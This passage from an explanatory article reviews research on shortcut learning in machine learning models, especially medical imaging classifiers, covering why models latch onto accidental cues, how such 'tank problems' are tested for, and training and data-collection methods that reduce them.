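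A model that relied only on the stable cue would have been right every time. The trained model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the answer and about 30% when it did not. The training loss had fallen almost to zero, so the test errors were not caused by stopping training too early.

Puli and colleagues trace this to log loss, which keeps falling as a model's margins grow. The margin on an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of the dividing line. In a linear model, this pushes training towards a rule that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. The shortcut is ten times as large as the stable cue, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute as much. Using the shortcut alone would misclassify about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those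 by memorising their random noise. The researchers prove that, if the shortcut is large and reliable enough and there is enough noise, combining the shortcut with memorised noise takes smaller weights than any rule that relies more on the stable cue.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the loss so that it no longer rewarded ever larger margins. In the artificial task, the model then relied on the stable cue. The change also helped on three common datasets, including one of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. On the photographs, accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% with ordinary training to between 79.4% and 82.8% with four versions of the new loss. These are averages over only two runs, but all four versions did better than ordinary training on all three datasets.

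The two accounts partly conflict. Shah and colleagues note that a network with the largest possible margin would have used the complex features along with the simple one, but their network used only the simple one. Puli and colleagues object that a preference for simple features describes the start of training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later. Each explanation fits the data its supporters designed, and real images probably share some properties with both datasets.

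### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Training data don't always determine whether a model will use a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights, and then gave them harder tests.

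Fifty copies of one image classifier had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

The same thing happened with medical images. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin classifier also varied in accuracy for some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

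For language, the researchers trained BERT from scratch five times, then trained 20 models from each version on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. Their scores on HANS, where shared words are a misleading cue, varied much more and barely correlated with the standard scores (a correlation of 0.07).

A test on hospital records resembles the work on the timing of blood tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury, using records from 703,782 patients. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models did worse, and their scores varied more. In two models that differed only in their random seed, these changes altered the decisions for mostly different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model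 trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary held-out data, so the models had not needed to rely on it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the misleading cue improves the internal score. They give the example of ink beside skin lesions, which can reflect information that the doctor had and the photograph lacks. By the log-odds argument, the hospital in the pooled pneumonia data is another example. With a structural failure, retraining with a new seed should produce much the same fault, and removing the fault will lower the internal score. With underspecification, some retrained copies may avoid the fault without scoring lower, but the internal test cannot identify them. Underspecification might also explain why Rafferty and Rajan, who trained each network with a single seed, found external AUCs as different as 0.88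 and 0.54 among closely related chest X-ray networks.

### Whether larger pretrained models are less prone

*Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), a review, says that foundation models generalise well and can transfer what they have learned to new tasks. This could help because a model that reads the lungs better has a larger term for the lungs in the log-odds sum, so the hospital matters less. If the evidence from the lungs favoured pneumonia by 10,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, the correct probabilities would be nearly equal, at 99.98% for Mount Sinai and 99.2% for NIH.

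But broad pretraining can also make the hospital easier to recognise, and it does not change the link between hospital and disease in the data used for final training. Kina and Petersen similarly argue that if a model can detect a chest drain and drains are correlated with the label, nothing in ordinary training discourages it from using them.

Their experiment provides evidence for both views. They selected X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and, apparently, 25% of the others did. They tested each model on an aligned comparison, in which all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and none of the others did, and a misaligned one, in which this was reversed. A model that used only the drain would have an AUC of 1 on the aligned comparison and 0 on the misaligned one.

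| Model | AUC, aligned | AUC, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet and fully retrained | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| MedSigLIP, a medical foundation model, left unchanged except for a new classifier | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, another medical foundation model, used in the same way | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The foundation models depended on drains much less than the DenseNet did, but they were still far less accurate when the drain was misleading. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the researchers retrained the whole DenseNet but trained only a small classifier on top of the foundation models. Retraining could have made the DenseNet better at detecting drains. The test set also had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from an imperfect network.

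*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that what retraining encourages a model to keep or discard matters more than how much of the model it changes, and so cautions against blaming retraining in general. The review also reports that on PathoROB, the benchmark of tissue images, models whose embeddings contained more technical information made more errors when researchers deliberately linked medical centres to labels. This result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the ability to identify a centre from the embeddings.

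Results for language models are also mixed. The large general-purpose ones did better than the older RoBERTa on only some of the tests with missing words. An earlier result from D'Amour and colleagues suggests one reason averages can mislead. They retrained 30 copies of a large image model that had learned from a much bigger collection than ImageNet. On photographs with very low contrast, its average accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 9.1% for a smaller model, but the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points instead of 0.8, so the larger model's robustness to this change depended more on the random seed.

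## How tank problems are found and prevented

A model can have a tank problem even if it is large and scores well on internal tests, so developers have to look for the problem directly. Most tests for it and most methods of prevention work only if somebody has already guessed what the accidental cue might be.

### Tests for a suspected cue

The cases so far supply most of the standard tests.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
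|---|---|---|
| Test the model on data from a new source | Cues that the new source lacks | Cues that exist everywhere, such as chest drains |
| Score the model within each source | A model that ranks patients by their hospital | Cues that vary within a hospital, such as one department's scanner |
| Train a model on the suspected cue alone | Data in which the cue predicts the answer | Whether the full model uses the cue |
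| Hide the part of the input that should matter | Data or models that do not need that part | Cues inside the hidden part |
| Match positive and negative cases on the suspected cue | A model that depends on the matched facts | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Train models that encode an attribute more or less strongly | Unequal error rates that depend on the attribute | Attributes that nobody recorded |

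Developers can train a cue-only model before they build anything else, because it needs only the dataset. Scoring a model separately on each source takes almost no extra work if the records name the source. Matching requires more data and removes real links between the cue and the disease, as it did for the hip-fracture detector, so a matched score is best read alongside the unmatched one.

An external test is the most expensive of these methods, and its result depends on which outside data the developers choose. Varoquaux and Cheplygina argue that test data should match the people on whom doctors will use the model. For a tool that selects which moles a dermatologist should see, the test data should be photographs of moles that no dermatologist has examined.

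### Hiding the organ

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021), Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues propose some quick checks to run before an external test, and try them on a network that detects pancreatic cancer in CT scans. Their data had the same weakness as the early Covid-19 collections, because the 82 normal scans and the 82 scans with tumours came from different public collections. The normal scans were made on Philips and Siemens scanners, and the scans with tumours on General Electric scanners.

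The team prepared four versions of every scan and trained a separate network on each version. One was a "noise image" with no recognisable anatomy. To make it, the team subtracted each slice of the scan from the next, which removes most of the body, and averaged small uniform patches of what remained.

| What the network saw | AUC on held-out scans of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
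| Scan with the pancreas blacked out | 0.97 |
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Noise image | 0.98 |

The network given only the pancreas scored lowest, and the one given no anatomy scored highest. Each held-out set had only 17 scans, so the differences between 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 mean little, but a network should not be able to detect pancreatic cancer from noise.

The network trained on whole scans also did very well on scans with the pancreas blacked out, which shows that it did not need the pancreas. Maguolo and Nanni's evidence from hiding the lungs was weaker because they trained a new network on the altered images instead of testing one trained on the originals. All of the networks did significantly worse on 116 patients from outside the two collections.

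Mahmood and colleagues say that a network should score about 0.5 once the target is gone. That is a little too strict, since a tumour in the pancreas can block the bile duct and cause changes elsewhere in the abdomen. The black patch also kept the outline of the pancreas and tumour, so the network might have picked up clues from the patch's shape. Neither problem affects the noise images.

The checks do not identify the cue. The scanners, the timing of the contrast dye and the processing software could all have contributed, and the public collections omit some of the settings needed to tell their effects apart. Hiding a region also cannot expose a cue inside it. If developers covered the lungs in X-rays of collapsed lungs, they would usually cover the chest drain too, and the score would fall whether the network had been using the lung or the drain.

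### Varying what a model encodes

A network's internal values may reveal a patient's age or hospital even if its diagnosis does not depend on them. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a test for whether the information matters:

1. Give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, that draw on the same internal values.
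2. Train many copies with different weights on the age output. A positive weight pushes information about age into the internal values, and a negative weight pushes it out.
3. For each copy, measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from the internal values.
4. Check whether the copies that encode age more weakly also have more equal error rates across ages.

Researchers trained 125 copies of a model to detect fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays. They then repeated the experiment on two altered training sets, one with a wider age gap between patients with and without fluid, and one with roughly no gap. A negative correlation in the table means that copies with less information about age were fairer.

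| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Wider gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test worked as expected when the researchers changed the link between age and disease. They also compared copies of the network that encoded age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the copies trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on data with the wider gap. How well a network encodes a patient's age therefore does not show how much it relies on age.

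The result for a skin classifier is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the classifier was much less sensitive to acne in older people. The correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause. Acne may look different in older patients, or the data may include too few of them. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the X-rays, and a result just short of significance is weak evidence that there was no shortcut.

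Their definition is also narrower than the one used for tank problems. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The hospital cue in the pooled pneumonia data greatly improved the internal score, so a developer who measured performance only on such data could wrongly conclude that the cue was not a shortcut.

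### Whether saliency maps reveal an unsuspected cue

Saliency maps exposed the bubbles in the insect photographs and the tag in the horse pictures when nobody had been looking for them, so they appear to work without a prior guess about what the model is using. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how far such successes can be relied on by building networks with faults they had chosen.

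The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The maps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty network processed an image containing it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when a sound network ignored it, so a highlighted tag did not prove a fault. None of the four mapping methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, which has no edge or object to highlight.

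A developer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. To imitate this, the team compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for untagged images. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on the team's scale. The maps differed, but a developer usually has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and two sound networks might also produce different maps.

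The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers for the faulty classifier.

| What participants saw | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
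| Training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for how much chosen concepts mattered | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but the median answer was a rejection only among participants who had been warned and saw concept scores. Concept scores require the user to name the concept first. The maps may still have helped slightly, since unwarned participants who saw them gave the faulty classifier a 3 and the sound one a 4.

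Explanations helped more in the wolf and husky experiment, where the students had studied machine learning and the snow was easy to see. Together, the two experiments suggest that explanations work best when the cue is visible and the audience knows what a misleading cue is.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each of three cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes, then trained the classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound network. On new networks, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

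Explanations therefore contain information about the fault that people often cannot see. But the classifier had learned from networks with the same cue, and a developer could build those networks only after thinking of the cue. So the experiment does not show that the method can find a cue nobody had considered.

Some mapping methods have a more basic weakness. *RoentMod* (2025) cites research in which maps barely changed after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, so the maps probably showed edges in the image and little about the network. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a map is only a measurement. Somebody has to propose what it means and test whether that explanation predicts the network's output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag.

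Cues that people cannot see need another approach. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) builds on earlier work with brain scans, which compared the maps of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease with those of networks that predict sex or race. Where the two kinds of map agree, the disease network may be using the demographic information. A developer still has to choose which attribute to compare.

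Running many detectors together reduces false alarms but does not remove this limit. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 20 methods in one software package and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three raised an alarm every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms but would have missed a weak shortcut, which only five methods detected. The package also looks mainly for information about an attribute that the user has supplied, and Brown and colleagues found that the presence of such information is a poor guide to whether a model uses it.

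### Explanations or proven accuracy

If explanations are this unreliable, it might be better to ask only whether a model works, as some philosophers of medicine argue. They point out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, as they did with aspirin for decades. They argue that because knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy, careful tests of benefit protect patients better than a plausible explanation of the mechanism, and requiring one can delay something useful. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes this argument and several replies to it.

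One argument against opaque models is that a model that finds only correlations is dangerous if nobody can inspect it, and could weaken patients' trust in doctors. Another is that developers could in principle replace any opaque model with a readable one. People who put accuracy first respond that readable models often take much longer to build.

Theunissen and Browning doubt that either accuracy in testing or explanations of a model's outputs are enough to justify relying on it. Google's detector of diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit images, but in clinics many photographs were blurred or dark, and the system became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Developers often produce explanations with a second machine learning system, so a doctor has to rely on two systems. Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", an account of how the developers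 chose and tested the data, which patients the system suits, and who checks that it keeps working.

The defenders of accuracy are right that a trial on the intended patients, at the intended stage of care, would settle whether a tank problem causes harm. The trial would reveal the harm even if nobody knew what the misleading cue was. Accuracy on stored data, however high, cannot show whether a model would cause such harm.

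The asthma case is the best argument for also being able to inspect a model, because doctors running a trial would have discovered the danger only by sending patients with asthma home.

Inspection can also raise false suspicions. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients for whom age raised the risk of kidney disease, then trained a model only on those in hospital. It learned that older patients had a lower risk. This was correct for hospital patients, because both age and kidney disease made people more likely to be in hospital, so the younger patients there were more likely to have the disease. The model's most important input was an insulin prescription. Insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation, but the prescription indicated diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs.

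A doctor might reject the pattern for age, although it would predict well in similar hospitals. The doctor might also stop the insulin, which would do harm. Carriero and colleagues conclude that these methods describe the patterns a model has learned but do not establish causes. An odd pattern is a reason to ask how the data arose and what decision the model will inform.

### Preventing the link when collecting data

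The most reliable way to prevent a tank problem is to break the link between the cue and the label before training, for example by randomising the order of the work, as Dietterich advised after the insect project.

Randomising helps less when there are few occasions to randomise. Suppose the army plans four outings, two of which will turn out cloudy, and picks two at random for the tanks. Of the six possible pairs, one puts both tank days under cloud and another puts both in sunshine, so weather has a one in three chance of separating the photographs perfectly. It is safer to photograph the wood with and without tanks on every outing. For the same reason, a hospital study should use every scanner for both sick and healthy patients, as far as their care allows.

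Researchers who inherit their data can balance it instead. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B has 10,000, of which 100 do. To raise B's prevalence to A's 30%, the researchers could keep all 100 of B's positive images but only about 233 of its 9,900 negative ones. They could also keep all the negative images and give each a small weight in training. Either way, the model's probabilities would no longer fit hospital B and would need rescaling.

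Balancing can leave performance almost unchanged when the imbalance is smaller. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, networks trained on data balanced for age had an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data, and were fairer. Removing information about age from networks trained on the wider gap only halved the unfairness. However, balancing protects only against the factor researchers balance. Pneumonia could be equally common at two hospitals and still be linked to a particular scanner within one of them.

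None of this prevents a model from using traces of medical care, because doctors do not insert drains or mark moles at random. The remedy is to collect data from the stage at which the model will be used: photographs taken before anyone marks the skin, X-rays taken before treatment, and records that stop before the doctor's first order.

### Training for the worst-off group

When developers cannot fix the data, they can change the training objective. Waterbirds, a classic benchmark for such methods, consists of photographs of birds placed on backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and a good model should recognise the birds in all of them.

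Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a rule based on the bird's shape is right 90% of the time in every group. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Average accuracy in training | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 0% |
| Shape of the bird | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours the background. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead. If *L*(*g*, θ) is the average loss in group *g* for a model with settings θ, the objective is

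choose θ to minimise max over *g* of *L*(*g*, θ).

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss. A model that relied on the background would have a very high loss for waterbirds on land, so these images would gain weight until relying on the background no longer reduced the weighted loss.

On its own, this fails with large networks because they can memorise every training image. The loss then falls close to zero in all four groups, leaving nothing to correct, even though the network still does badly on new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by penalising large weights more heavily or stopping training early. This raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one sentence-pair task, while average accuracy stayed high.

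Group DRO requires someone to label the groups, and each group must have some examples. The tank story would not meet these requirements. With no photos of tanks in sunny weather, there would be no loss to measure for that group. Medical datasets can come close to missing a group entirely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that medical data are often scarce, and that patients without the shortcut make up a small minority.

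### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a correction that takes less computation. A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers detect into an answer. Developers first train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last. They then fit a new last layer to a small set of images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. The background doesn't predict the bird in these images, so giving it weight wouldn't improve the new layer's answers.

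The method works only if the network learned the bird's shape even though its answers depended on the background. That is plausible for a network pretrained on many kinds of photograph, but it may not always hold, since Shah and colleagues found networks whose answers did not depend on the complex features at all. If the earlier layers had discarded those features, a new last layer could not recover them. The developers also still need to know the cue to balance the images.

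### Looking for links that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, does not require anyone to name the cue. It needs data from several sources, called environments, and a record of which example came from which. The model has two parts: Φ, which extracts features from the input, and *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the condition they must meet. In words, the method looks for the Φ and *w* that

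minimise the total loss over all environments, provided that *w* is the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately.

Suppose that tanks and empty woods are equally common at two sites. Cloud matches the presence of a tank in 95% of photographs from one site and 75% from the other, while a visible tank shape matches it in 80% at both. Ordinary training would prefer cloud, which is right more often on average, at 85%. But a cloudy sky should give a 95% probability of a tank at one site and 75% at the other, so the best classifier based on cloud differs between the sites. The best classifier based on shape is the same at both, because a visible tank shape should give an 80% probability at either site.

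The method would keep cloud as a cue if it matched the label at the same rate at both sites, because nothing in the data would then show that it was unstable. The method can also reject a good cue. The same shadow on the lungs implied a much higher probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so the method would reject the shadow unless the researchers first made pneumonia equally common in both datasets.

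*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the mathematical guarantee covers only linear models, and only if the training environments differ enough. Solving the problem exactly is generally infeasible because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment, so researchers use an approximation.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods of this general kind by comparing nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven collections of data, each drawn from several sources. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best published results on all seven.

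Choosing a model's settings is part of the difficulty. Developers normally pick the settings that score best on held-out data, but held-out data from the training sources contain the same misleading cues as the training data. If developers use data from a new source to choose the settings, they can no longer use that source to test how the model performs on an unfamiliar one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings.

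Their result means that a new method should be compared with a well-tuned ordinary model. It does not show that ordinary training avoids tank problems, because sources can differ in many ways without containing a cue that is strongly linked to the label, and an average across such sources may be a poor guide to cases where they do contain one. As a further reason for caution about new methods, Mahmood and colleagues cite a study in which methods that seemed to overcome misleading cues improved results only by restraining the model in a general way.

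### When nobody knows the cue

Several methods try to work without group labels. One common approach is to train a first model, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give them more weight when training a second. If the first model relied on the background, its mistakes should include many waterbirds on land. But they will also include mislabelled and unusually difficult images. In the tank story, the first model would make no mistakes, so there would be no examples to give more weight.

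Recent work has not removed this obstacle. UNMASK, the 2026 method that searches for shortcuts in text, still left BERT little better than guessing on the misleading sentence pairs. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) observes that methods for detecting and measuring shortcuts still give developers little information about how to reduce them. Its method leaves the trained model unchanged and looks for image regions where intervening in the model's internal processing changes its performance. This could help where retraining is impractical, but someone still has to decide whether a region contains a shortcut or a sign of disease.

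Training methods for preventing tank problems work best when a developer knows the accidental cue and has at least a few examples that contradict it. When the cue is unknown, the methods depend on variation in the data, such as a second site where the cue is less closely linked to the label. If the cue matches the label in every example, no training method can determine from the data alone whether the developer meant the model to learn the cue or something else that also fits the labels. A person has to supply that knowledge or collect different data.

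### Reporting where the data came from

Doctors and regulators can judge these risks only if developers describe their data. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to describe separately where their development and evaluation data came from. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend using data from several institutions, with explicit rules for which patients to include and a description of their demographics and disease. They also recommend setting the test data aside before any processing and using at least several hundred test cases.

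Regulators care about how often developers use test data as well as where it came from. Mahmood and colleagues quote the US Food and Drug Administration, which "discourages repeated use of test data in the evaluation" of software that helps doctors interpret images. A team that tries 20 versions of a model on the same data from an outside hospital and reports the best one has chosen it partly by luck. The team may also have chosen a version whose shortcut works at that hospital.

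Luck matters even in large public competitions. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging competitions, each with two test sets. In five of them, the typical variation between a model's two scores was larger than the gap between the winner and a model at the edge of the top 10%. They also report that only 15% of 410 popular computer science papers used a statistical test.

One of the most useful things researchers could publish for exposing tank problems is a table counting the positive and negative cases from each source, with the patients' ages, the equipment used, and whether treatment had begun. Such a table would have shown at once that the healthy patients used to train some early Covid-19 detectors were all children.
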